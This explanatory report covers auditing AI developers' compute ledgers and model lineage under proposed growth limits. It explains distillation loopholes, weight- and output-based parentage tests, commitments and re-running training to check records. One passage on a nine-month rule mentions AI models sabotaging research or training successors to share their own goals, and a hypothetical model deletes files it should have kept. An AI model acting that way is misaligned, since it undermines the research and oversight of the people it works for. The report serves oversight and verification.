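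One week's percentages cannot provide the ledger's opening figure because they include no total, and a week in July may not resemble the rest of the year. Anthropic also expects the numbers to shift if developers coordinate on pacing. But the company would struggle to argue that a fuller ledger is impossible. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, quotes it calling compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research.

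### Misclassified work

An entry can have the right hours, chips and dates and still be false because it gives the wrong purpose. The links in Dean and Larsen's log would help an auditor find such entries:

| False entry | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| A capabilities experiment listed as safety research | The job's code and data, or a later model that uses its results |
| Making synthetic data listed as serving customers | An internal access key, or the same text in a training dataset |
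| An AI agent's research listed as routine internal use | Links to the research jobs that the agent launched |

The sample of 30 projects would catch large errors more reliably than small ones. Projects are sampled in proportion to their compute, so one that used twice as much is about twice as likely to appear. If mislabelled projects account for 10% of the compute in the sampled categories, the chance that all 30 draws miss them is 0.9^30, or about 4%. If they account for 2%, the chance rises to about 55%. Drawing a mislabelled project only helps if the auditor recognises it, which requires looking at the job as well as the developer's description of it.

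Many disputes over what counts as capabilities work would be honest, because a tool that helps researchers understand a model may make it safer and also help them improve it. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, look for a definition that would still work if companies reframed their projects to avoid the label. They start from the simplest definition, which counts everything an AI company does as capabilities work, and allow exclusions such as narrow safety research and narrow product development. They would drop these two exclusions if they proved too hard to judge. In doubtful cases, they would rather count harmless work as capabilities work than miss work that speeds up AI. They ignore activities that use very little compute.

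That preference works well for a cap on the research share. Under a growth limit on capabilities compute, it can understate growth, because counting doubtful work in the base year raises the opening figure. Suppose a developer had 40 units of clear capabilities work and 8 doubtful units last year, and has 66 clear and 8 doubtful this year. Clear work grew by a factor of 1.65, which exceeds a limit of 1.58. With the doubtful work included in both years, growth is 74 ÷ 48 = 1.54, which is within the limit. The ledger should therefore give doubtful work its own class, so that an auditor can calculate growth both ways. A limit on total compute would remove the need to classify doubtful work, but it would also restrict compute for safety research and for serving customers.

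### A specimen ledger

The invented entries below cover the training run from the earlier example, a failed run on the newer chip at a ratio of 2.5, and a month of serving customers on A100s. The full ledger would also name each job's owner and link to its logs.

| Dates in 2026 | Workload and class | Chip-hours | H100-equivalent hours | FLOP performed | FLOP needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 June–16 July | Pretraining; capabilities | 11 million (H100) | 11 million | 1.6 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^25 |
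| 3–9 August | Reinforcement learning, abandoned; capabilities | 0.4 million (newer chip) | 1 million | 0.09 × 10^25 | 0.09 × 10^25 |
| 1–31 August | Serving customers, output not used in training | 5 million (A100) | 1.6 million | 0.06 × 10^25 | 0.06 × 10^25 |

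## Recording which models descend from which

A compute ledger can understate the compute used to make a model even when every entry is correct, because each entry covers one job and not the earlier models that the job built on. Suppose each developer's largest model may use at most 1.58 times the compute of its largest model the year before. A developer whose largest model last year took 4 × 10^25 FLOP may train one with up to 6.3 × 10^25 FLOP this year. If it instead trains last year's model further with 5 × 10^25 FLOP and reports only the new work, its growth appears to be 5 ÷ 4 = 1.25. The model's full total is 9 × 10^25 FLOP, so the actual growth is 2.25, which exceeds the limit.

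A limit on the developer's total yearly compute closes part of this gap, since last year's ledger already contains the first 4 × 10^25. But it doesn't count the compute used to make a parent model that came from another company, because that compute is recorded in someone else's ledger or not at all.

### Ways to build on an existing model

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) describes several techniques that let a developer stay under a fixed threshold by reusing a model. The same techniques would lower measured growth under any limit that does not take parent models into account.

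Fine-tuning is the simplest way to make one model from another. It usually adapts a model's abilities more than it adds to them, but a developer could also train an old model on general data for so long that the result is in effect a new model. Pistillo and Villalobos would therefore count fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute, whether at once or in stages. They derive the figure from a published formula in which a model's loss is proportional to compute^(−0.15). Loss varies by about 1% by chance, so they look for a fall of 2%, which takes 0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144 times the compute, or 14.4% more, which they round up to 15%.

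That 15% cut-off now looks too high. Epoch AI, in an essay written with staff of Google DeepMind, compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, which probably started from it. The extra training for reasoning likely took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute, so it would have fallen below the cut-off. Together with longer thinking time, that training raised the score on a test of graduate-level science questions from 48% to 77%.

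Distillation can save far more compute. Pistillo and Villalobos put the saving at up to about tenfold, and give similar figures for "kickstarting" and "reincarnation", two related methods in reinforcement learning in which a trained system helps a new one to learn. Results vary widely, though. In one experiment, distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60% less compute, a 2.5-fold saving, while the developers of a small model called MiniMA used 50 times less. Pistillo and Villalobos also warn of an "incognito" teacher, a model above the threshold that the developer never releases and uses only to train a smaller one for sale. Regulators could miss such a teacher if they check only released models.

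A developer can also enlarge a model by making its trained weights part of a bigger network and training the result. Published savings range from 20% to 76% of the compute needed to train the bigger network from scratch. In one case, training the small model took 1% of the total compute, and the enlarged model matched an ordinary model's performance using about half as much compute.

### What a lineage entry should contain

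A lineage record needs an entry for each training stage and for anything else that changes a model's weights. The entry should give:

- a hash of the finished weights and of each parent's weights, a hash being a short string that a computer calculates from a file and that changes if any part of the file does;
- how the developer used each parent (its weights, its outputs or both);
- the stage, such as pretraining, reinforcement learning or merging;
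- the sources of the training data and, for data that a model wrote, which model wrote it;
- the compute, with references to the matching ledger entries;
- the start and end dates;
- the data centre and cluster, so that an auditor can compare the entry with the chips that were there.

If a model has no parent, the entry should give the random seed instead, so an auditor can check that training began from random weights.

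Some of the stages involve little or no training. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) lists quantisation (storing the weights less precisely to save memory), pruning (removing the less important weights) and merging (combining the weights of several models, often by averaging). Quantisation changes the hash even though the model behaves almost as before, so comparing hashes can prove that two files are identical but not that two models are unrelated.

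Model-written data needs its own line because generating it can take a lot of compute. Epoch AI estimates that the synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4, which came from GPT-4o, took about 25% as much compute as phi-4's pre-training. The record should also include reward models, which are separate models that score answers during reinforcement learning. Developers may run them on millions of answers. Developers also use models to filter training data and build practice tasks, so a complete list of parents could become very long. A regulator could let developers group the minor ones, as long as the ledger still counted their compute.

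Software companies already have two tools that could record some of this information. A bill of materials lists the components of a program, and an AI version can list parent models and datasets. With model signing, a developer uses a secret key to sign the hash of a model, and anyone with the matching public key can check who signed it and whether the file has changed since. Neither tool shows that the listed parents are the real ones. A developer can sign a false bill of materials, although the signature would make it hard to deny having written it.

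The invented record below covers a family of four models. Merging models by averaging their weights requires them to have the same shape and works best when they share an ancestor. Model C therefore starts from a copy of B, in addition to learning from B's answers.

| Model | Parents | Stage | Data | New compute (10^25 FLOP) | Finished | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | None (random weights) | Pretraining | Web text, books, code | 4 | 1 December 2025 | Site 1 |
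| B | A (weights) | Continued pretraining | Newer text and code | 1 | 1 August 2026 | Site 1 |
| C | B (weights and outputs) | Fine-tuning | Answers written by B | 0.7, including writing the answers | 5 September 2026 | Site 2 |
| D | B and C (weights) | Merging | None | About 0 | 10 September 2026 | Site 2 |

### How much of the parents' compute to count

The total for D depends almost entirely on the rule for inherited compute. All figures are in units of 10^25 FLOP:

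| Rule | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count new compute only | 4 | 1 | 0.7 | About 0 |
| Add the full totals of all parents | 4 | 5 | 5.7 | 10.7 |
| Count each ancestor once | 4 | 5 | 5.7 | 5.7 |

Adding the totals of D's parents, B and C, counts A and B twice, because C's total of 5.7 already includes B's total of 5. Counting each training run once gives 4 + 1 + 0.7 = 5.7, in units of 10^25 FLOP. Double counting would put D at 1.07 × 10^26 FLOP, above a threshold of 10^26 such as the one in California's SB 53, when its true total is just over half that. If A was last year's largest model and the largest model may grow by a factor of at most 1.58, D would exceed the limit with double counting, at 2.7, but comply without it, at 1.4. If only new compute counted, this year's largest model would be B, with a quarter of A's compute.

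Each entry needs its parents' hashes so that an auditor can tell that the A in B's history is the same model as the A in C's, and avoid counting its compute twice. A single figure for inherited compute would not be enough. If the developer had bought C from another company with a note giving only a total of 5.7 × 10^25, nobody could tell how much of that overlapped with B's total.

Counting the full ancestry can give a small model a very large total. If a start-up used 10^22 FLOP to train a small model on B's answers, the model's total would be about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, although it would be much weaker than B. A start-up whose largest model last year took 10^24 FLOP would appear to have grown fiftyfold. Under a growth limit, it could hardly use a frontier model's answers.

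Pistillo and Villalobos suggest two remedies for fixed thresholds. A regulator could cover any distilled model whose teacher was above the threshold, or it could make the threshold ten times lower for distilled models. Under a growth limit, the equivalent of the lower threshold would be to multiply the student's compute by ten. Nobody would then need to know the teacher's history. But if real savings range from 2.5 to 50 times, a factor of ten could overstate the saving fourfold or understate it fivefold, and errors of that size are far too large for a limit of 1.58.

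The simplest workable rule is probably to apply the growth limit to the developer's total compute and to count parent models from outside the developer separately. The developer's own past models are already in the ledger.

### The EU's one-third rule

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) normally treat a company that modifies somebody else's model as the provider of the new version, with a provider's legal duties, if the modification takes more than a third of the original model's training compute. The threshold is relative because training on the same amount of extra data takes more compute in a larger model. The new provider must document only its changes and the data it added. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, most fine-tuning will fall below the threshold. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission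 will base its enforcement on them.

By contrast, the European Commission treats everything the original provider itself does, from the start of the large pre-training run onwards, as development of the same model. If one company made A, B and C, they would therefore count as one model whose compute kept rising.

The result would change if a different company made each of the three models. B's maker added 25% to A's compute, and C's maker added 14% to B's. Neither addition exceeds one third, so neither company becomes a provider, even though the two modifications together come to 42.5% of A's compute. The 15% rule guards against this because Pistillo and Villalobos would add up successive modifications.

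The Commission expects a modification to change a model significantly if it uses more than a third of the original model's training compute, but smaller modifications can do so too. DeepSeek's R1-Zero went from 10% to 71% on a mathematics competition during reinforcement learning that took about a fifth of its base model's pre-training compute, according to Epoch AI. The one-third rule would also be a poor way to decide which compute counts under a growth limit. A developer could add up to 33% to the compute of its largest model each year and report no growth. That is more than half of the 58% increase that a limit of 1.58 allows.

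### The nine-month rule and later fine-tuning

Under one option from the AI Futures Project, a developer could use a model for AI research only if the model had finished training at least nine months earlier. This rule depends entirely on dates in the lineage record. In the example, the developer could use A for research from 1 September 2026 and B from 1 May 2027. One purpose of the rule is to delay when AI models become able to sabotage research or to train their successors to share their own goals. The public would also normally get access to a model before it started speeding up research inside the company.

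The proposal does not settle whether later fine-tuning restarts the nine months. If fine-tuning doesn't restart them, the developer could call B a fine-tuned version of A and use it from 1 September, a month after finishing it. The EU's definition would make this worse, since A and B would count as one model. A company could keep improving a model for nine months and then use the latest version immediately.

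If every change restarts the wait, the rule is much easier to audit. The auditor compares the hash of the model doing the research with the hash in an entry at least nine months old, and any difference means that the model is too new. The entry should carry the date of the last change to the weights, because a developer can make a model like D by merging, without any training. The drawback is that repairs are delayed. If the developer discovered in October that A sometimes deleted files it should have kept, and fine-tuned it to stop, the repaired version could not be used for research until the following July.

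A compromise would be to exempt small repairs that don't raise a model's capability scores. But a small amount of fine-tuning could change what a model tries to do without changing its scores, which the rule is partly meant to prevent. An auditor would therefore need to inspect the training data as well as the scores. The strict version seems like a better starting point, since the company could keep using the unrepaired model with closer monitoring.

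The auditor would also have to decide which activities count as AI research. The AI Futures Project thinks this is feasible after some trial and error. It also mentions an alternative, which is to cap the capability of the models used for research. This would avoid the question of dates but require reliable capability tests.

### Testing parentage from the weights

If a developer claims that B has no parent, an auditor can compare its weights with A's. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) developed a test based on the order of a network's hidden units, the small components inside each layer. This order is arbitrary when training starts, so the 500th unit in one model has no particular resemblance to the 500th in a model trained separately. Fine-tuning, however, leaves the units where they were. The test pairs each unit in one model with the most similar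 unit in the other and measures how often the two units in a pair are in the same position. It then computes a p-value, the probability of a match at least this close if the models had started from separate random weights.

Zhu and colleagues ran the test on all 210 pairs among 21 models with the same design. It identified all 69 related pairs, with extremely small p-values. One of the models, Llemma, had trained on another 750 billion tokens after Llama 2, equal to 37.5% of the tokens used to train Llama 2 itself. The test can therefore detect a model's parent even after a modification large enough to exceed the EU's one-third threshold. It also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, came from Llama 2.

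Rearranging a model's hidden units makes this test fail but doesn't change the model's answers. A second test compares parts of the network that have to be rearranged together. It detected every related pair in the experiments, including models in which Zhu and colleagues had retrained single layers from scratch. It has no mathematical guarantee about its rate of false alarms, but its results on 141 unrelated pairs were consistent with chance.

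A positive result shows that two models are related, but not which came first or whether both descend from a third model. The auditor still needs dates to decide which is the parent, and the ledger to find out how much compute went into it.

*modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) presents a newer tool that is quick enough for routine screening because it samples 100 to 300 megabytes of a model instead of downloading about 15 gigabytes. On published models with well-documented histories, it identified the right parent in all 13 cases and raised no false alarms in 107 comparisons between unrelated models. With so few comparisons, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3%.

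Their tool can also estimate the proportions in a merge, because the weights of a merged model are roughly a weighted average of its parents' weights. For the model Monarch-7B, whose maker had published proportions of 36%, 34% and 30%, it estimated 37.1%, 34.7% and 29.1%. It could similarly show how much of D came from C, but only if the auditor had C. When Bin Adil and Aamir left a model's true parent off the list of candidates, the tool attributed 44% of the model to a grandparent. An auditor would therefore need an archive of the developer's checkpoints, including those of unreleased models.

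The tool can miss enlarged models because it cannot yet line up models with different numbers of layers. It found no match for SOLAR-10.7B, which its makers built by extending a 32-layer model to 48 layers. The second test from Zhu and colleagues may do better because it can compare every layer of one model with every layer of another. They used it to trace the layers of Llama 3.2-3B back to the larger model from which Meta had cut them. Shrinking a model seems to leave the evidence largely intact. In *Training Leaves Traces* (2026), a similarity score that is near 1 for related models still averaged 0.94 on small GPT-2 models after pruning had removed 30% to 70% of their weights.

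### Testing parentage from the outputs

Sometimes an auditor can send questions to a model but cannot examine its weights. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, test for descent in this case by giving the suspect model and its possible parent the same random openings of text and counting how often both choose the same next token. They then compare the suspect with a set of unrelated "control" models in the same way. If the suspect agrees with the possible parent significantly more often than with any of the controls, they conclude that one model descends from the other.

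On more than 600 models, the test found 80% to 90% of the true parent-child pairs, and 90% to 95% of the pairs it reported were correct. These error rates make the test more useful for choosing which models to investigate than for proving a violation. The models tested had at most 4 billion weights, far fewer than a frontier model. Heavy retraining can cause the test to miss a real parent. Two independent models for the same specialised task, such as medical diagnosis, can look related because they tend to give the same answers, especially if the controls are general-purpose models.

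Nikolić and colleagues assume that nobody is trying to defeat the test. *Stemma* (2026), a newer method for models that an auditor can only query, makes the same assumption. Deliberate evasion is also a problem for weight tests, and Bin Adil and Aamir point to published attacks on methods that researchers had thought robust. A strong match with an undeclared model is therefore good evidence that the declared history is false, but finding no match is only weak evidence that it is true.

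*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) offers tests with exact p-values for whether one model descends from another. An auditor can use them with only query access to the suspect model. The tests require the parent's training data and either a lot of text from the suspect model or retraining several models. Outsiders would rarely get the training data, but an auditor inside the company that trained the parent might.

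### Detecting distillation

Weight tests cannot detect distillation, because a student that starts from random weights inherits none of its teacher's weights. Zhu and colleagues classify such a pair as independent by definition. In the example, C started from a copy of B, so a weight test would link them. If C had started from random weights instead, its developer could leave B out of the record and report 0.7 × 10^25 FLOP instead of 5.7 × 10^25, and a weight test would not reveal the omission.

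The developer's own logs are the best evidence here, since they should show B writing the answers that C trained on. Without them, an auditor can look for traces of the teacher in the student. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, found that a student on its own reveals little, but that comparing it with its own earlier checkpoint works much better. For each possible teacher, they calculate

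score = loss of the earlier checkpoint on the teacher's answers − loss of the student on the same answers.

Suppose a candidate teacher's answers have a loss of 0.95 under the earlier checkpoint and 0.80 under the student. The score is the difference, 0.15, which means the student has become much better at predicting that teacher's answers. If the other candidates all score around 0.03, the first is probably the real teacher.

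When Rawat and colleagues knew that a student model's teacher was among the candidates, they nearly always identified it. They were right about all 19 students they had trained and about seven published models that had learned from DeepSeek-R1. The right teacher had the highest score after as few as 32 training examples.

It was harder to tell whether any of the candidates was a model's teacher. The test was 83% accurate for new students of teachers already used to set its cut-off, and 61% accurate for students of new teachers. Guessing would have been 50% accurate. The test detected one of the seven students of Llama 3.3, which doesn't write out its reasoning. When Rawat and colleagues hid DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and used only its final answers, they never identified it as the teacher. Many companies publish only summaries of their models' reasoning, so an auditor would need the teacher's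 full outputs from the company that runs it.

This method also requires a checkpoint from before the suspected distillation, which is a practical reason to require developers to keep checkpoints for as long as a growth limit depends on them. If no such checkpoint survives, *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) proposes a way to identify the teacher from text that the teacher and student currently produce.

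Two other approaches need more preparation. In *Poster*, Chen and Du (2026) train "shadow" models, some with the teacher's reasoning and some without, and see which group the suspect model resembles. In a preliminary study with one small teacher, they identified every distilled model at a significance level of 2%. Training shadow models of frontier size would be expensive. The teacher's owner can instead watermark the model's outputs by slightly biasing its word choices in a pattern that software can recognise. *TextSeal* (2026) reports that such a pattern remains easy to detect in students trained on the text. A regulator could require watermarks in all model-written training data, though Rawat and colleagues cite evidence that later training can often weaken or remove them.

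### Parents whose history nobody has

More than 60% of the models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, list no parent, according to a count that Bin Adil and Aamir cite. Disputes about a model's origin can also stay unresolved. In July 2025, an anonymous group reported that a pattern in the weights of Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE had a correlation of 0.927 with the same pattern in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, whereas unrelated models usually score between 0.3 and 0.7. Huawei denied that its model came from Alibaba's. The group's analysis then went offline, and no neutral party was able to repeat it.

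An auditor can often estimate the compute used to train a model whose weights are public. If the model has 70 billion weights and its maker says it trained on 15 trillion tokens, the usual formula gives 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Without the number of tokens, the estimate is much less certain.

If a modifier does not know the original model's training compute and cannot estimate it, the European Commission's one-third rule uses the legal thresholds instead. The cutoff becomes a third of 10^25 FLOP if the original model is in the EU's "systemic risk" class, which normally covers models above 10^25 FLOP, and a third of 10^23 FLOP otherwise. For an original model that took 9 × 10^24 FLOP, the cutoff falls by a factor of 90, from 3 × 10^24 to about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which gives the modifier a good reason to find out the real figure.

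Under a growth limit, a high estimate of an outside parent model's compute would raise next year's allowance, just as a high estimate for missing records would. If a developer used 4 × 10^25 FLOP of its own this year and the regulator added 5 × 10^25 for an open model it started from, next year's allowance would rise from 6.3 × 10^25 to 14.2 × 10^25. Any developer could therefore raise its allowance by downloading a large model. If the regulator counts outside parents at all, it should count them only when checking this year's growth, and never in the opening figure for next year.

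Whether models that others publish freely should count toward a developer's limit is a policy choice. Casper and colleagues would leave them out, which keeps the accounts simple and lets small companies build on open models. But a developer at its limit could then still advance by adopting a stronger open model. If the rule leaves these models out, the lineage record should still name them, so that the regulator can see how much of a developer's progress began elsewhere.

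When a developer buys a model, it can require the seller to hand over the model's lineage record and ledger entries as a condition of the purchase. It has less power when it only pays to use a closed model, because the owner has no reason to tell a customer how much compute went into the model, and even less reason to tell a rival that is training on its answers. If both companies are under the same growth limit, the regulator can look up the teacher model's compute in its owner's ledger without showing it to the student model's developer. If the teacher model is in a country outside the agreement, the regulator would have to estimate its compute.

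## Fixing training records in time and checking them by re-running

Compute ledgers and lineage records are files on a developer's own computers, so the developer can edit them. It may want to change them years later, once it knows how much extra compute a higher figure for 2026 would have allowed. To make such changes detectable, the developer can give an outsider a short fingerprint of each record, called a commitment, on a known date. An auditor can check whether the record was accurate in the first place by repeating short stretches of the training and comparing the results.

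### How a commitment works

A developer fixes its records in time in five steps:

1. It calculates a hash of every checkpoint, data file and ledger entry.
2. It arranges the hashes in a Merkle tree. To do this, it joins them in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats the process until only one hash remains, the root.
3. It chains the roots by including each month's root in the calculation of the next, so that a change to an old month would alter every later root.
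4. It lodges the latest root with an outsider, such as a regulator, who notes the date.
5. It keeps the files, because nobody can reconstruct a file from its hash.

Suppose four checkpoints have hashes h1, h2, h3 and h4. The developer calculates h12 from the first pair, h34 from the second, and the root from h12 and h34. To show later that the third checkpoint was in the tree, it gives the auditor that checkpoint, h4 and h12. The auditor hashes the checkpoint, combines the result with h4 to get h34, calculates the root from h12 and h34, and compares it with the root the regulator holds. The auditor doesn't need to see the other three checkpoints. In a tree of a million files, checking one file takes only 20 extra hashes.

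A hash reveals almost nothing about a large file, but a short entry, such as a single compute total, is less safe because an outsider could hash every plausible total until one matched. The developer should add a long random number to each short entry before hashing it.

A commitment proves that a record existed on a certain date and has not changed since, but not that the record was true. Suppose a developer used 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026 and lodged the root of its compute record in January 2027. If it recorded the correct total but changes it to 4 × 10^25 in 2028, the altered file will not match the root. If it recorded 4 × 10^25 from the start, the false file will match.

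A developer might also submit two versions of the same year's ledger and later present whichever is more convenient. The regulator can prevent this by accepting one root per developer for each period, publishing the list of roots, and treating any later version as a restatement.

### Shavit's 2023 scheme

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, combined commitments with re-running in a scheme for enforcing rules on large training runs. (Chinchilla was a language model from 2022.) It would work as follows:

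1. At random moments, software built into each AI chip briefly freezes the chip and copies the part of the model's weights in its memory. It hashes this snapshot and stores the hash where the chip's owner cannot alter it, or sends it to a server that the inspector trusts.
2. The developer keeps a training transcript for every run, consisting of the training data in order, the settings and a series of checkpoints.
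3. The inspector picks chips at random from a register of owners, checks their serial numbers, looks for signs of tampering and reads the stored hashes.
4. For each hash, the developer has to produce a transcript of the training that led to those weights.
5. The inspector re-runs randomly chosen segments of the transcript to check that it is genuine, then examines whether the run broke any rules.

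Shavit also calculated how many chips an inspector would have to examine. If the threshold is about 10^25 FLOP and a developer has 100,000 H100s, a 30-day training run at the threshold would occupy about 3,800 of the chips at full speed, or 3.8% of them. If each chip takes a snapshot every ten days on average, about 95% of those chips will hold at least one. A randomly chosen chip therefore has about a 3.6% chance of holding evidence of the run, and examining 63 chips a month gives a 1 − 0.964^63 ≈ 90% chance of finding some. This amounts to roughly 770 chips a year.

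This calculation only guarantees detection of runs at least twice as large as the threshold, because a snapshot from the first half of such a run would not show a violation. Shavit thought missing a smaller excess might not matter much, because performance improves slowly with compute. But a factor of two is far too coarse for a growth limit of 1.58. The inspector could halve the threshold, but would then have to examine about twice as many chips. For a growth limit, the transcripts are probably more useful than the snapshots, because an auditor can use them to calculate each run's compute and add up the total for the year.

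The scheme also has gaps that Shavit acknowledged. Many older chips lack the necessary security features, and some chips do other work, such as climate modelling, that would have to be exempt. Shavit presented the scheme as an unfinished design with open problems.

Two of Shavit's suggestions would help with opening figures. A developer could commit to its settings and training data before a run begins, so that it could not afterwards make up a transcript to fit the snapshots. This is difficult in reinforcement learning, where the model produces much of its own training data during the run. Companies could also start publishing hashes of their transcripts now. A company that commits to its 2026 records before anyone has chosen a base year has less reason to inflate them.

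### Proof-of-learning and proof-of-training-data

Shavit borrowed the re-running step from proof-of-learning, a 2021 method for showing who trained a model. The developer saves a checkpoint every k steps, a step being one adjustment of the weights. The verifier checks that the starting weights look random and then chooses some pairs of neighbouring checkpoints. Starting from the first checkpoint in each pair, the verifier repeats the k steps on the recorded data and accepts the segment if

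‖W′ − W‖ < ε,

where W is the second checkpoint in the record, W′ is the result of the re-run, and ε is a small tolerance. Forged transcripts have passed some of the early checks of this kind.

Shavit considered the auditor's problem harder than the one proof-of-learning was meant to solve. The developer has the real transcript to work from and may be willing to use more compute to produce a false one than it used on the original run. But for an opening figure, a sufficiently good check would remove the benefit of cheating. If a developer can produce a convincing record of a training run only by doing the training, it must have used the compute it claims.

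Proof-of-training-data is a related method that tests whether a developer trained a model on exactly the data it declared. One version relies on the fact that a language model predicts a text unusually well just after training on it. By testing successive checkpoints, an auditor can tell roughly when the model saw each batch of data. But Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, point out that this version is poor at detecting undeclared data. It is therefore better suited to catching training that a developer invented to inflate last year's figure than training it left out of this year's.

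Liu and Sharma's system records every training step. It takes a compact fingerprint of the weights before and after the step, hashes the data, and adds a signed entry to a chain. It also re-runs randomly selected steps. A false step would have to alter many weights at once to leave the fingerprint unchanged, and a re-run can detect such a widespread change more easily.

In tests on language models with 100 million to 2 billion weights, the system slowed training by at most 19% and used at most 11% more memory. The largest of these models is about a hundredth the size of the model in the specimen ledger. The practical version also assumes that the developer cannot alter or imitate the disguised program that signs the entries. That assumption may be acceptable for research papers, which Liu and Sharma had in mind, but rival governments would probably want a stronger guarantee.

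The system could also help verify lineage records, because an auditor with access to the training data can check whether it contains a particular text. In the family of models described earlier, the auditor could take answers from model B's logs and check whether model C was trained on them.

Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, tested whether an auditor could avoid re-running training by looking for unusual patterns in a run's statistics, such as the size of each adjustment to the weights. This exposed some kinds of tampering, but invented runs that copied the statistics of real ones passed every statistical detector tested, and only re-running caught them. The models had at most 500,000 weights, so the exact detection rates may not apply to frontier models. The result is still a good reason not to accept a developer's activity logs as proof of training just because they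 look realistic.

A checkpoint has to include the optimiser's state as well as the weights. The optimiser, the program that adjusts the weights, usually keeps running averages from earlier steps, and without these a re-run will go wrong from the start. In *OVIG* (2026), a similar design, the developer therefore commits to both.

### Why a re-run may not match exactly

Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions affects the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. It rounds 100 + 0.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. AI chips divide long sums among thousands of small processors, which can finish in a different order each time. Two runs of the same training therefore give different results even when the developer is honest, and the difference tends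 to grow with every step.

One solution is to accept small differences between the re-run and the recorded checkpoint. Nguyen and colleagues divide the difference by the distance the weights moved during the segment, so if the weights moved 2 units and the re-run ended 0.01 units from the checkpoint, the difference is 0.5%. They set the tolerance by re-running parts of a run they knew to be honest. If the tolerance is too tight, honest developers will fail, and if it is too loose, some false segments will pass. The complete system in *SciCheck*, including the statistical tests, rejected up to 4.4% of honest runs, so an auditor should treat a failure as a reason to investigate.

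The other solution is to force the chips to add numbers in a fixed order. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, report that this slowed the training of a model with 7 billion weights by 1.6% to 8.2% on eight H100s. The slowdown is much greater when several chips share the work within each layer, as they often do for large models. The settings now available for this case reduce the bandwidth between the chips by 64% to 89%. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think custom software could avoid most of that loss.

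A fixed order guarantees an exact match only on the same type of chip with the same software. The auditor may also need to arrange the chips the same way, because a smaller cluster would divide the sums differently.

### How many segments to check

Suppose a fraction s of the segments in a record are false and the auditor re-runs k segments chosen at random. The probability of finding at least one false segment is

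1 − (1 − s)^k.

If 1% of the segments are false, 300 checks find at least one with a probability of 1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%. The number of checks needed falls quickly as the false share rises:

| False share of segments | Checks for a 95% chance of finding one | Checks for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 10% | 29 | 44 |

To exaggerate an opening figure, a developer often has to invent a large share of it. A developer that used 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP but reports 4 × 10^25 has invented 12.5% of the reported compute. 23 checks would have a 95% chance of finding some of the invented compute, and 300 would be almost certain to. Small exaggerations are harder to detect, but they only matter for a developer that is already very close to the limit.

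The calculation depends on how the auditor draws the sample. The auditor should draw segments in proportion to their compute, or the sample would consist mostly of small experiments rather than the few large runs that make up most of the total. The developer must also be unable to predict which segments will be drawn. Nguyen and colleagues use random numbers generated only after the developer has lodged its commitment, such as the hash of the next block on a public blockchain.

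Even a clear mismatch may have an innocent explanation, because chips occasionally give wrong results without reporting a fault. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say it is still an open problem to distinguish these faults from deliberate changes. Re-running also cannot reveal a training run that the developer never recorded, however many segments the auditor checks.

### Keeping several past years checkable

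The auditor can only re-run a segment if the developer kept the checkpoint at its start. More frequent checkpoints make each check cheaper but take more storage. The specimen ledger's pretraining run produced a model with 200 billion weights. If it took 500,000 steps, and a checkpoint with the optimiser's state takes 10 bytes per weight, each checkpoint is 2 terabytes (TB):

| Steps between checkpoints | Number of checkpoints | Storage | Compute for 300 checks, as a share of the run |
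|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100,000 | 200,000 TB | 0.3% |
| 50 | 10,000 | 20,000 TB | 3% |
| 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 TB | 30% |

Saving a checkpoint every 50 steps looks like a reasonable compromise. The original run took 46 days on 10,000 H100s, so re-running 3% of it would take about 14 days on 1,000 H100s. If the auditor spreads the 300 checks over the whole year's ledger, the checks take about that much compute per year rather than per run.

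The cost rises when old years have to stay open to checking. In 2031, for example, a regulator might want to re-run training from each of the previous five years. At 14 days for each year, that would take 70 days on 1,000 chips, which is affordable. Having the right chips would be harder, because by then the developer may have scrapped its H100s, and newer chips will round numbers differently.

The simplest answer is to do most checks soon after each year ends, while the original chips are still running, and to keep the signed results. A regulator could also keep a small cluster of each generation of chip in working order, with the matching software, in case new evidence casts doubt on an old figure. Newer chips could serve as a fallback if the auditor had measured, while both types were available, how far honest re-runs on the two tend to differ.

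Nguyen and colleagues reduced storage 5- to 17-fold by deleting the segments that the verifier did not draw. In the example above, the developer would keep 300 starting checkpoints of 2 TB each and the 0.4 TB of weights at the end of each segment, or 720 TB instead of 20,000 TB. But a later auditor who distrusted the first one could only repeat the same 300 checks and could not draw a new sample. Deleting files during a run also reveals some of the draws before the run is over, which they acknowledge as a weakness. The sampling formula assumes that the draws stay hidden until the developer has committed to the whole run.

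Keeping only a few checkpoints and regenerating the rest would not help much. If the developer kept one every 5,000 steps, each of the 100 intervals would contain about three draws, and reaching them would mean repeating most of the run.

The developer has to keep the training data as well. If a privacy request or an expired licence forces it to delete some of it, nobody can re-run the segments that used the deleted data. An auditor should probably treat those segments like any other missing record.

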